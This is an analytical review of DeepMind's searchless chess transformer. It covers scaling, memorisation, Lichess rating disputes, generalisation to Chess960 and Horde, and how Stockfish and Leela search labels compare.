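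DeepMind's network evaluates each position in a puzzle separately and carries no plan from one move to the next. To solve a puzzle that starts with a sacrifice, it must rate the sacrifice highly before the follow-up is on the board, then find the follow-up from the new position alone. If its success rate on a two-move puzzle is 95.4% and the moves are independent, it finds each move about 97.7% of the time. Some of the puzzles are very hard, with ratings up to 2867.

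### Size of the network and the dataset

To test how much these results depend on scale, the team trained networks of 400,000 to 34 million parameters on 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million games. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, improving on the training data while getting worse on new positions. The overfitting disappeared with 100,000 games. More data improved the final puzzle score at every network size, and larger networks generally did better.

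The team concluded that strong play appears only at sufficient scale. That is true of its training method, in which the network starts with no knowledge of the board, but *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs much less data. Language models write short programs that each compute some feature of a position, and a prediction model then learns from these features. When trained on 200,000 positions to predict Stockfish's win percentages, this method compared favourably with a transformer trained on 50 million. That transformer followed DeepMind's training method but had only a tenth of DeepMind's data for predicting the values of positions, so the result doesn't show that such programs could match the full-size network. It does suggest that DeepMind's network uses a lot of its data to learn things about chess that a programmer could write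 down.

### Depth

A transformer's layers run one after another, so a network with more layers can carry out a longer chain of calculations. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that more layers might let a network learn longer step-by-step calculations like those in a search. They tested this idea with networks that had different numbers of layers but roughly the same number of parameters, so the deeper networks were narrower.

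In the February version, puzzle accuracy rose from 62.3% with 2 layers to 76.2% with 4 and 81.3% with 8, then fell to 80.4% with 16. In the October version, the gains levelled off later, at around 16 layers. The trend was also less regular, and the 4-layer network did worse than the 2-layer one.

In the tests, a very shallow network plays worse than a deeper one with the same number of parameters. This is consistent with some kind of look-ahead across the layers, but equally consistent with early layers working out which pieces attack which squares and later layers judging the consequences. Depth helps in many tasks that involve no planning. The levelling-off also doesn't prove that 16 layers are enough for chess, because at a fixed number of parameters each extra layer leaves less capacity for the others.

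### Which positions the network trains on

How the team sampled positions had the largest effect in any of these tests. Every chess game begins in the same position and many follow popular openings, so a few early positions make up a large share of those in real games. The team had removed duplicates, which gave a rare endgame the same weight as the starting position. As a check, it trained another network on positions drawn as often as they occurred in the original games.

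In the February version, that network solved 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the network trained without duplicates. It chose Stockfish's top move 48.2% of the time, compared with 63.0%. The team attributes the difference to the greater variety of positions a network sees when duplicates are removed. The tests also favoured variety, because the test positions contained no duplicates and puzzles rarely come from the first few moves. The difference might therefore be smaller in complete games, which always include the opening, but the team did not report an Elo comparison.

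### Architecture

DeepMind chose a nearly standard transformer to test what a general method could do. Later work has shown how much a chess-specific design can add. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) used one token for each of the 64 squares and tested different ways of representing how the squares relate to each other. A standard transformer, including DeepMind's, labels each token with its place in the sequence. Monroe and Chalmers also tried a method that learns a separate relationship for every pair of squares, which makes it easy to connect two distant squares on the same diagonal.

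In a small network, switching from the first method to the second raised move-prediction accuracy from 57.4% to 59.3%. Doubling the network's size would have added about 1.5 points. The comparison of the two methods is the paper's cleanest evidence about architecture, because everything else stayed the same.

Monroe and Chalmers's largest network, with about 240 million parameters, solved 93.5% of DeepMind's puzzles and had a rating of 2347 on DeepMind's scale. Its puzzle score matched that of the 270M network in the February version, and it used about 30 times less computation per move. Most of this saving comes from how it chooses a move. It outputs probabilities for all moves in a single run, whereas DeepMind's network runs once per legal move, which Monroe and Chalmers count as 20 runs. Per run, their network needs only about 1.7 times less computation. When it evaluated every legal move,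 as DeepMind's does, its rating rose to 2385 and its puzzle score to 97.6%.

Their network also learned from different data, 500 million games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search, so the stronger play may come as much from the data as from the design. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) have since developed a way of relating the squares that adapts to the geometry of chess. Their architecture added more than 100 Elo points to Leela.

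### Could the network have memorised its answers?

Although the network trained on 15.3 billion scored moves, only 14.7% of the positions in the test set also occur in the training data. Most of these come from the first few moves of a game, and the team kept them because removing them would have made the test less like real chess.

The overlap can explain only a small part of the results. The 270M network matched Stockfish's top move in 69.4% of all test positions. Even if it had memorised the answer to every repeated position, it would still have matched Stockfish in about 64% of the new ones. The puzzles give stronger evidence, since only 1.33% of their starting positions occur in the training data. If the network had solved all of those from memory, its accuracy on the rest would be 95.3%, compared with 95.4% overall.

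The network is also too small to store a simple table of answers. If each of its 270 million parameters uses 32 bits, the network has just over half a bit for each training label, while recording one of 128 bins normally takes 7 bits. A good compression scheme could reduce the bits needed per label, because so many labels are close to zero. But to compress them that far, the network would need to find regularities in the data, which could also help it in new positions.

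The network's openings don't look memorised either. With duplicates removed, the starting position occurs once in each pass through the data, so in 2.7 passes the network trains on each possible first move only about three times. Chess games also diverge quickly, so larger samples add few repeated positions. A sample of 10,000 games contains about 59 different positions per game, and a sample of 10 million games still contains 53 per game.

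These counts include only exact matches. A test position might differ from a training position by one unimportant pawn, and the network could then reuse the answer without understanding much. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* partly addresses this concern by removing whole types of position from ChessBench before training, such as those in which a player has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network completed 54.7% of puzzles of the excluded types, compared with 58.8% of ordinary ones. It was trained to predict moves, not win percentages, but the small drop makes it unlikely that networks like these rely on close matches in their training data.

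Even without memorising positions, a network could learn thousands of tactical patterns, such as a trapped king or an overloaded defender, and combine them in positions it has never seen. The puzzle results and the small overlap with the training data don't show whether the network does this or calculates future moves.

### What the DeepMind team concluded

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that ordinary supervised training can distil a good approximation of Stockfish into a transformer, and that the approximation holds in positions the network has never seen. They see this as a reason to treat large transformers as a powerful way to approximate algorithms rather than as "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. The results support this view if approximating an algorithm means reproducing much of its output, but they don't show that the network follows anything like Stockfish's procedure.

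A player that uses state-values has to generate the position after each legal move, which could be called a search one move deep. The team therefore limits its claim of playing without search to the networks that predict action-values or moves. Networks trained on the same number of state-values or action-values differed little in playing strength.

The team also acknowledges that its best network remains weaker than Stockfish. In February it wrote that all its scaling experiments suggested that a large enough network with enough data would close the gap, but that it could not be certain. The October version of the paper describes perfect distillation as "still beyond reach" and offers ChessBench as a benchmark for further attempts.

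The team did not test the network under official tournament conditions, and it warns that opponents who played the network many times might learn to exploit its fairly predictable moves. The team did not try every way of making the network stronger, because its main aim was to see how well a network could approximate a search-based engine. The team also notes that the method needs a strong player to supply the labels and is unlikely to produce a network much stronger than that player.

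## How far its strength holds against other opponents and in unfamiliar positions

DeepMind's 270M network earned its rating of 2895 in 174 blitz games against people. In another 228 games on Lichess, mostly against bots, it reached only 2299. If both ratings were on a single scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299. The network's strength seems to depend on its opponents, and tests of similar networks suggest that it also depends on how closely the positions resemble the training data.

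### Why people and bots give different ratings

The network earned the lower rating while accepting games from anyone, but people made up less than 4.5% of its opponents because they rarely challenge bots. For the higher rating, the team refused all games with bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on, so the network has to convert winning positions against them, which it does poorly. People and bots also form nearly separate player pools, so their ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more severely than people.

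The separate pools probably explain much of the gap, because a given rating must indicate more strength among bots than among people. Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, is rated 2940 against bots. According to one regular player, most grandmasters have Lichess blitz ratings between 2600 and 2800. If the two scales matched, a grandmaster rated 2800 would score about 31% against Stockfish, which is too high given that the best engines are far stronger than any person.

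The network's style of play is also evidence for the tactical explanation. The team recruited chess masters to study the network's games, and they described an aggressive style, with many sacrifices and a preference for moves that set the opponent difficult problems, even if those moves were not the best. In one game against a person, the network gave up a piece to expose the enemy king. Stockfish rated the sacrifice as unsound, but the opponent missed the narrow path to an advantage and blundered six moves later.

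The masters could explain most of the network's losses to bots by a single tactical blunder in each game. Engines rarely miss the chance to punish such mistakes. In one game, the network's bishop captured a pawn at the edge of the board, and White replied with a pawn move that cut off the bishop's retreat and exposed it to the queen.

In another game, the network strongly favoured taking a knight with its rook and rated its own position as better. Stockfish and the masters both judged the opponent's position to be better. By its next move, the network's estimate also favoured the opponent. Even a short search might have exposed the mistake, because it would have evaluated the position after the opponent's reply.

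Monroe and colleagues later repeated part of the comparison with engines by entering DeepMind's published networks in a new tournament, where they fixed the largest one's rating at 2299. The 136M network received a rating of 2257 and the 9M network 2044, both within 20 points of DeepMind's figures. Two searchless players using the group's own 191M network reached 2374 and 2466, so DeepMind's largest network is no longer the strongest of its kind.

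### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

A grandmaster title requires, among other things, an official rating of 2500 in slow games. Soon after the February version of the paper appeared, a critic argued online that a Lichess rating of 2900 might only just correspond to that level. The critic guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above official ratings for equally skilled players, and thought the gap might be larger at the top, where the site mostly pairs strong players with weaker ones. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion, had a peak Lichess rating 500 points above his peak official one. Subtracting 300 points from the model's 2895 gives about 2600, comfortably above the requirement, but subtracting 500 gives about 2400. A regular Lichess player disagreed, saying that players with lower titles rarely exceed 2800 in blitz there.

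The critic also asked whether the people who play against bots are typical players, since Lichess does not pair bots with people automatically and a person has to find one in a list and challenge it. One of the paper's authors replied that many opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using secondary accounts. The network would gain few points for beating such an account and lose many for losing to it, which would have made its rating too low.

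The author added that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people ranging from beginners to grandmasters. The critic then revised the post and accepted that the bot was as good as described.

The 6–0 result is good evidence of strength, because a player only as strong as the grandmaster would win six games in a row less than 2% of the time, even if draws were impossible. The longer record is harder to interpret because it doesn't include the number of draws or the opponents' ratings. Also, when a player wins nearly every game, its estimated rating depends heavily on the few games it didn't win. With no draws, four losses instead of two would lower the estimate by about 120 points.

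All of these games were fast. More time lets a person calculate further but doesn't change the network's estimates. Because nobody has tested a searchless network at classical time controls, Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks and speak of master strength. They know of only one reported set of games against a person outside Lichess blitz. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes those games, in which a Leela network called BT4, playing without search, won 5–0 against a player rated above 2100. This is weak support for the title's claim, because a player rated 2300 would win five in a row against a 2100-rated opponent about a quarter of the time if no games ended in a draw.

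The evidence supports grandmaster strength for DeepMind's network in online blitz. Its strength in slow games is unknown but probably lower relative to people, who would make better use of the extra time.

### Repeated positions

DeepMind's network receives the current board and two move counters but no record of earlier positions, so it can't account for the rule that allows a draw when a position occurs for the third time. Suppose it is winning easily in two games and can move to the same position in both. In one game the position is new, and the move has a value of 95%. In the other the position has already occurred twice, so the move allows a draw and has a value of only 50%. The network's input is the same in both games except for the move counters, so it has no reliable basis for giving the two moves different values. If it gives them the same value, that value will be badly wrong in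 at least one game.

The network's predictable play makes this worse. If the opponent moves a piece back and forth, the network may keep giving the same reply and so repeat the position. An opponent who knows of this weakness could use it to get a draw from a lost position.

The team added a test for repetition that usually keeps a winning player from making the final repetition and lets a losing one take the draw, but it applies only when that repetition is about to happen. An opponent might be able to give check repeatedly, leaving the king only two squares to move between. By the time the third repetition is due, every alternative may lose, and the player would have needed to prevent the checks several moves earlier.

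Goldberg (2024), in *Grand-master Level Chess without Search*, uses this defect to argue that the network has not learned the rules of chess and could not have learned them from single boards. He adds that the repetition rule would be hard to learn even from complete records of strong players' games, which contain few useful examples because such players know the rule and rarely allow a repetition when they are winning. A commenter on his essay replied that the problem is the input, since a person who saw only one board couldn't detect a repetition either.

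The missing information is easy to supply. Monroe and colleagues' networks receive the current position and the seven before it. Those eight positions are just enough to show that a move would complete the shortest possible threefold repetition, in which each side moves a piece out and back twice.

### Indecision in won positions

In a game against a person, DeepMind's 9M network could force checkmate in three moves, starting with a knight check. It played a different knight check that led to mate in five. The labels rate every forced mate at 100%, so the network was not trained to prefer faster ones. A player could choose a move rated 100% on every turn while the number of moves to checkmate rises from 5 to 6 and falls back to 5.

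Even a player with exact values could wander like this for a while. The fifty-move rule would eventually stop it, because either side can claim a draw after each has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Near that limit, the value of a move that wasted time would fall to 50%, and the player would have to choose one that made progress. DeepMind's network does receive the move count, but it probably saw few training positions close to the limit. A simpler solution would be to lower each label slightly for every extra move to mate.

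The team lets Stockfish choose the move when the five best moves all look winning. Goldberg objects that this brings search back into a player presented as working without it, and he is right about the moves Stockfish chooses. The rule can turn a likely draw into a win, but the team did not report a rating without it, so its effect on the Lichess ratings is unknown. It probably matters less against people, who often resign before the network has to finish the game. The rule also doesn't apply when only three or four moves win, so the network has to choose among those by itself.

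### Does such a player have a plan?

Goldberg takes this wandering as evidence that the network has no notion of a plan and doesn't even represent the fact that other moves will follow. For example, two rooks against a lone king is a textbook win, but it requires moving the rooks in a particular order. Since nearly every rook move keeps the win, the network might move them aimlessly for a long time. No grandmaster would do this, so in Goldberg's view the network does not really play like one.

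The same commenter replied that a system can behave like a competent planner without explicitly planning. Parasitoid wasps capture caterpillars through a long series of actions, which the commenter compared to reflexes that trigger one after another. Similarly, a short program could carry out the two-rook checkmate by reacting to each position.

The commenter is right that a player needs no memory to finish a game. A player that always makes a move that brings checkmate closer will win, even if it chooses each move separately. The wandering is therefore a failure to plan well, caused by the labels, and the lack of memory only makes it worse. The wandering doesn't show whether the network represents future moves when it chooses the present one.

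Training a network on Stockfish's chosen moves would not necessarily solve the problem. When several moves had the same value, Ruoss and colleagues arbitrarily labeled one of them as the best. If several moves force mate, the labeled move may therefore be one that takes longer to do so.

### Chess960

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on the back row into one of 960 arrangements, the same for both players. The pieces move as usual, but memorised openings are of little use. Ruoss and colleagues tested their 9M network at Chess960 against bots on Lichess, where it was rated 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. They concluded that the positions were too different from the training data for their models to handle.

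This comparison is only rough because Lichess rates Chess960 in a separate pool. The team also tested only its smallest network. But the shuffled starting positions do not seem unusually lopsided. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) gives Stockfish's evaluation of all 960. On average, White starts ahead by 0.33 pawns, compared with 0.28 in the standard position.

### Following the rules in unfamiliar positions

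Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár ran a more controlled test in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a 270M model to predict the move Stockfish chose, after removing from the data all boards where a player had extra pieces of one type or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards arise only after a pawn promotes, and they made up 0.43% of the data. No program filters out the model's illegal moves, so it has to rely on the rules it has learned.

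The model was tested on several sets of about 1,000 positions each. The most extreme set consisted of artificial boards with 2 to 4 white rooks and 3 to 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
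| Bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

Random guesses from the full list of 1,968 moves would almost always be illegal. The model made four illegal moves on the unfamiliar puzzles, all subtle errors involving a pinned piece, which cannot move because it shields its own king from attack. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 cases, and the model made no illegal move in the other 338.

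These results suggest that the model learned how each type of piece moves, since a rule tied to familiar boards would fail on a board with 15 knights. In Chess960 games, 99.36% of the model's moves were legal, but at that rate it would still attempt at least one illegal move in about 23% of games in which it made 40 moves.

### Choosing good moves in unfamiliar positions

The last column of the table is harder to interpret because starting positions usually offer several reasonable moves, so a move can differ from Stockfish's first choice and still be good. The model's choice was among Stockfish's ten best in 88.8% of the Chess960 starting positions, but chance alone could produce a similar figure. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and only about 12 remain without the single-square pawn moves, which both players seldom make. A random choice from 12 moves would be among a given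 ten of them 83% of the time.

On boards with extra queens or many knights, one side may be so far ahead that dozens of moves win. The 2% match rate on the boards with knights and rooks is probably close to guessing, but it doesn't show that the model was turning won positions into draws or losses.

Puzzles avoid most of this ambiguity, and the model's success rate was only about four percentage points lower on the unfamiliar types than on ordinary ones. Solutions to the unfamiliar types were slightly shorter, averaging 3.4 moves instead of 3.7, so the true drop may be somewhat larger. The model still seems able to apply familiar tactics on boards with unfamiliar combinations of pieces.

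The losses were larger in whole games. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the model and five weakened versions of Stockfish in ordinary chess, Chess960 and Horde, another chess variant. For Horde, they used a related engine. The model also played on Lichess, where its games of ordinary chess in the table below were bullet games, which are even faster than blitz.

| | Ordinary chess | Chess960 | Horde |
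|---|---|---|---|
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against people | 14% | 57% | 76% |
| Lichess games drawn | 41% | 14% | 32% |

The tournament is the better comparison for Chess960, because Stockfish searches in the same way from any starting position and the opponents were the same in both forms of chess. The model's rating fell by about 240 points relative to the average of those opponents. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, so the drop did not come directly from how the model played the shuffled opening. The positions after those moves were evidently still different enough from ordinary ones to weaken its play.

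On Lichess, the model's rating was about the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so they get weaker in Chess960 too. This is plausible, but the ratings are poor evidence for it because the Chess960 opponents had much higher ratings and included many more people. Each form also has its own rating pool. A rating of 1550 was better than 48.5% of players in bullet, while 1571 was better than only 42.9% in Chess960.

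Draws by repetition may have narrowed the gap further. The model has no workaround for repeated positions, and Mészáros and colleagues link its many draws on Lichess to this weakness. It drew 41% of its bullet games but only 14% of its Chess960 games. If it had winning positions in some of the games it drew, this weakness lowered its rating more in ordinary chess than in Chess960.

### Horde and a change of goal

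Horde changes the aim of the game as well as the starting position. White has 36 pawns and no king, and tries to checkmate Black, who has the usual pieces. Black wins by capturing everything White has. The model was not trained on such boards, and its input does not indicate that Black's goal has changed.

About 96% of its moves in the tournament were still legal, but it finished last. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The text of the paper gives 76 wins as Black, but its table of results shows that 76 is the total for both colours, which also matches the score of 15%.)

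Mészáros and colleagues take the model's play as Black in Horde to suggest that it can pursue a new objective, because it had learned that capturing pieces is useful. But capturing pieces is also useful in ordinary chess, so the model could win some of these games without adapting. Black also has a slight advantage, winning 52% of Horde games on Lichess. The results show that the model can follow most of the rules on a very strange board, but give little reason to think it can work out a new strategy there.

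The same limits may not apply equally to DeepMind's 270M network. Mészáros and colleagues used smaller training batches, so their model processed only a sixteenth as many examples, and it is much weaker at ordinary chess. A stronger network might play unfamiliar positions better, but nobody seems to have tested DeepMind's on Chess960 or Horde.

### Random positions and general language models

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested language models that were not trained specifically for chess. They asked each model for the best move in 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random legal moves, and 500 boards with pieces placed at random. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave an illegal move in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of those reached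 by random moves and 51.6% of the random boards. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, without extended reasoning, the rates were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%, although some of its errors were answers in an invalid format. Newer models have since replaced both.

Pleiss and colleagues regard the increase in illegal moves as their strongest evidence that the models failed to generalise, because the rules are the same in all three groups. The model of Mészáros and colleagues, which was trained on half a billion chess positions and nothing else, played legal moves far more reliably on unfamiliar boards. The two studies used different boards, but the contrast suggests that a network trained on enough varied examples can learn to apply the rules beyond its training positions.

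The language models did much better with more reasoning. With moderate reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost an average of only 12 centipawns per move in the well-known positions. On the random boards it still lost 299, about the value of a knight. This measure counts an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns.

For comparison, Pleiss and colleagues tested Leela with two seconds of search per move. It never made an illegal move, but its average loss rose from 4 centipawns in the well-known positions to 54 on the random boards. Random boards often contain loose pieces and exposed kings, so a mistake there can lose many more centipawns than in a quiet opening. Part of the decline in move quality on unfamiliar boards may therefore occur because the positions are harder, even for a player that searches.

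## The search behind the training labels

DeepMind's network does not search when it plays, but all the evaluations it learned from came from Stockfish, which does search. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each of the 15.3 billion evaluations, or about 24 years of processor time in total. One could therefore object that the planning took place before training began. The network learned to predict the results of Stockfish's planning, and its strong play may be evidence of Stockfish's ability to plan more than of its own.

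Goldberg makes this objection in his essay. He estimates that Stockfish examines about 5 million positions per second on a four-core processor, or about 250,000 in 50 milliseconds. At that speed, it would have examined nearly 4 quadrillion positions to produce the labels. To score a move, Stockfish looks for the best continuation for both sides and evaluates the position at the end of it. A move that loses the queen four moves later gets a low score, even if there is no immediate threat on the board. The network receives the position, the move and the score, but not the continuation.

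### Watching games and asking an expert

It is hard to tell which moves in a chess game were good from the result alone, because the winner may have blundered and recovered, or may have been a weak player facing a weaker one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Goldberg expects a network trained to copy the winners' moves to learn a poor and confused strategy. DeepMind's network avoids the problem because Stockfish scores every legal move, including those nobody played.

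Goldberg also compares the network with human learners. A person studying one game per minute for 16 hours a day would need 28.5 years to get through 10 million games, yet some grandmasters are 13 years old. The network was trained on all 10 million games, with an expert's evaluation of every possible move in them. Goldberg concludes that we learn more about chess than about machine learning from its success, and that this success can't support claims about what language models learn from text.

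The commenter who disagreed with Goldberg about planning was certain that observation could be enough. In the commenter's proposal, an ideal predictor of Solomonoff's kind could work out the rules from game records, and a program like DeepMind's MuZero could then use them to reach grandmaster strength. But MuZero searches, so the rules would come from prediction and the planning from a separate program. The commenter's stronger objection is that simple imitation often does well in reinforcement learning, sometimes better than methods that learn by interacting. Networks trained on human games provide a way to test whether imitation does well in chess.

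Labels also limit what a network can learn about the rules. Stockfish scores only legal moves, so DeepMind's action-value network received no information about illegal ones. When Ruoss and colleagues let such a network choose from all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, it picked a legal move in only 0.5% of ordinary test positions. A network trained on Stockfish's chosen moves, which are always legal, did so 99.5% of the time.

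### Action-values, state-values and chosen moves

The DeepMind team compared the three kinds of label by training networks with 9 million parameters and having each pair play 200 games. In the first comparison, all three networks learned from the same million games. In the second, each learned from 40 million labels. The ratings below are relative to the network trained on chosen moves.

| Type of label | Labels from a million games | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of labels |
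|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-values | 1.6 billion | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State-values | 55 million | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Chosen moves | 55 million | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

When both networks are trained on the same games, the action-value network's lead corresponds to scoring about 79% against the state-value network. The two performed about equally when trained on the same number of labels, with a difference of 12 Elo points that is within the margin of error.

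Action values and state values are almost the same thing, because the value of a move is the value of the position it leads to, seen from the other side of the board. Scoring all the legal moves in a position therefore amounts to labelling about 29 more positions, most of which follow bad moves. The action-value network had 29 times as many labels from the same games as the state-value network, and those labels took 29 times as much search to produce, about 930 days compared with 32.

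The results so far support the objection, since more search produced a stronger player, but the network trained on chosen moves is an exception. Stockfish had to score every legal move to find the best one, so this network's labels also took about 930 days of search, yet it was easily the weakest of the three. In the second comparison, each of its labels took about 1.5 seconds of search, while each value took 50 milliseconds. A long search helps the network only if the label records enough of what the search found.

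A chosen move conveys very little information. Naming one move out of 29 takes at most 4.9 bits, whereas giving a value for each of the 29 moves, with 128 possible levels per value, could take up to 203 bits. The actual number of bits for the values is lower than 203 because many of them are close to zero.

The chosen move is also partly a matter of chance. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros and colleagues ran a newer version of Stockfish for 1.5 seconds per position and compared its moves with DeepMind's labels. They matched in only 63 of 100 test positions. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of a network's training on chosen moves goes toward predicting choices between roughly equal moves. The 270M network matches its labels 69.4% of the time, so it may differ from Stockfish about as often as two versions of Stockfish differ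 from each other.

The players that used values also ran the network many times per move instead of once. Leela's networks output both values and a policy, so the same network can play either way. In DeepMind's tournament, one of them was rated 2292 when it played its most probable move and 2418 when it chose by value. AlphaZero's network was rated 1777 and 1992, respectively. Part of the 250-point gap between values and chosen moves may therefore come from extra computation during play.

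Ruoss and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels. They suspect that it would largely close if the network learned from the engine's full distribution over moves, but they did not test this. Such a distribution might give three good moves 30% each and a losing move almost nothing. Researchers would have to construct it from Stockfish's action-values, whereas Leela's search produces one directly.

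### Longer searches for each label

Better labels should make a network stronger if the labels are the main limit on its strength. The team tested this with the small network by giving Stockfish more time for each move.

| Time per move | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 84.0% |
| 0.1 seconds | 85.4% |
| 0.2 seconds | 84.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 83.3% |

With only 1,000 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the test showed no clear benefit from searching ten times longer.

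This suggests that the network or the amount of training limited performance. On DeepMind's larger set of puzzles, Stockfish solves 99.8% with 50 milliseconds per move, so a perfect copy would fail about 1 puzzle in 500, while the small network failed about 80 in 500. The original labels were presumably right in nearly all of these cases, so a longer search could not have improved them.

For the same reason, puzzles are a poor measure of whether longer searches help. Longer searches might matter more in quiet positions, where 50 milliseconds may not be enough to tell two reasonable moves apart. They might also help the 270M network more, since it makes fewer mistakes. The team reported no playing strengths for this test and did not repeat it at full scale, which would have taken about 243 years of processor time.

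The quality of a label depends on the order in which Stockfish scored the moves, as well as on time. Stockfish stores earlier calculations in memory, and the team did not clear the memory between moves in the same position. The first moves scored therefore tended to get less accurate evaluations than the later ones.

### How Leela learns from its own searches

Leela needs no outside expert. It follows AlphaZero's method, which starts with a network whose parameters are random and has the program play against itself. Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

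$$q_a + \frac{c\,p_a\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $q_a$ is the average value the search has found after move $a$, $p_a$ is the probability that the network's policy gives the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $n$ is the total number of tries for all the moves in the position, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high $p_a$ that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

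Once the search has used up its budget, the program turns the visit counts into a probability for each move:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n_a^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b n_b^{1/\tau}}$$

The network then trains on these games. Its policy output learns to predict $\pi$, and its value output learns to predict whether the game was won, drawn or lost. The improved network guides the next round of searches, and the cycle repeats.

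Suppose the policy gives two moves 70% and 30%, but the search finds that the first one loses a piece five moves later. Out of 600 visits, 120 might go to the first move and 480 to the second. With $\tau = 1$, the network learns to predict 20% and 80%. In similar positions, the next search will favour the second move from the start, which leaves more visits for finding problems further ahead.

The network learns only to predict, but much of what is new in its training data comes from the search. Without the search, the policy would be learning to predict its own choices. Leela's training starts without a superhuman expert, which addresses that part of Goldberg's objection, but the part about search remains unanswered.

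Leela's values also differ from Stockfish's in that they come from the results of actual games. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that a model trained to imitate does not learn what will happen. But the players in those games search, so the values may be too high or too low for a network that has to continue without searching.

### Leela's strength without search

In February 2024, soon after DeepMind's paper appeared, the Leela project tested its networks on Lichess puzzles rated between 2200 and 2800. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* reports that its latest networks did significantly better than DeepMind's 270M model when they chose moves by value, and that the newest, BT4, did better even when it used only its policy. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* reports that BT4's policy was 270 Elo points stronger than that of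 the project's best convolutional network, an older design in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring squares. The project had not yet played its networks against DeepMind's, and it estimated the 270M model's rating from puzzles.

Monroe and colleagues later ran the games, in the 2026 paper that also introduced the human-move predictor Maia-3. Their 191M network learned from a fixed archive of games and took no part in Leela's loop. An older transformer had played those games against itself in 2024, searching 600 positions per move. They kept only games played after that transformer's strength had levelled off.

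| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191M network, by value | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| 191M network, by policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| DeepMind's 270M network | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela's convolutional network, by value | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Leela's convolutional network, by policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

By the Elo formula, the 191M network would score about 61% against DeepMind's when it plays by policy and 72% when it plays by value. When it plays by policy, it needs about a fiftieth as much computation as DeepMind's.

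These results show that a network can play very well by policy alone if it learns from a search's whole distribution over moves, which fits the DeepMind team's suspicion about chosen moves. They don't show that Leela's labels are better than Stockfish's, because the 191M network also has a design made for chess and receives the seven previous positions. Leela's convolutional network came from the same project and has a similar number of parameters, but its policy was about 200 points weaker than DeepMind's player.

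Monroe and colleagues also found that Chessformers reached almost the same strength whether a convolutional network or another Chessformer had guided the search that produced their training games. The group takes this to suggest that the oracle's strength matters far more than the type of network it uses. The comparison is good evidence that the type of network matters little, but weaker evidence that the oracle's strength matters a lot, because showing that would require varying the strength. In addition, DeepMind's small network gained nothing measurable when its oracle searched for longer.

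The 191M network surpassed the older network that had generated its training games. But its labels came from the older network together with a search, and search greatly improves play. One network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 by policy alone and 3,251 with its deepest search.

Visit counts are also an imperfect guide for a player that will not search. Moves that the policy already rates highly get visits early on, whether or not they turn out to be best. The search-free self-play of Miłosz and colleagues, which started from the 191M network, was also meant to correct for this. Training made a move more likely if the estimated chance of winning rose after it. A penalty discouraged the network from dropping moves that its original policy had rated highly.

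After 2,000 training steps, the best version was rated about 17 points above the original's 2374 and scored 52% against it over 1,000 games. Even this small gain may be overstated, because that version was the best of many. The network may already have learned most of what it could by training on the visit counts, or the further training may have been too short and too cautious to add more.

### Positions that no search has labelled

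The reply to Goldberg's objection is that the network also plays well in positions that were not labeled in its training data. It solved nearly all of DeepMind's puzzles, although very few of their starting positions occur in that data, so it must have learned something more general from Stockfish's labels for other positions.

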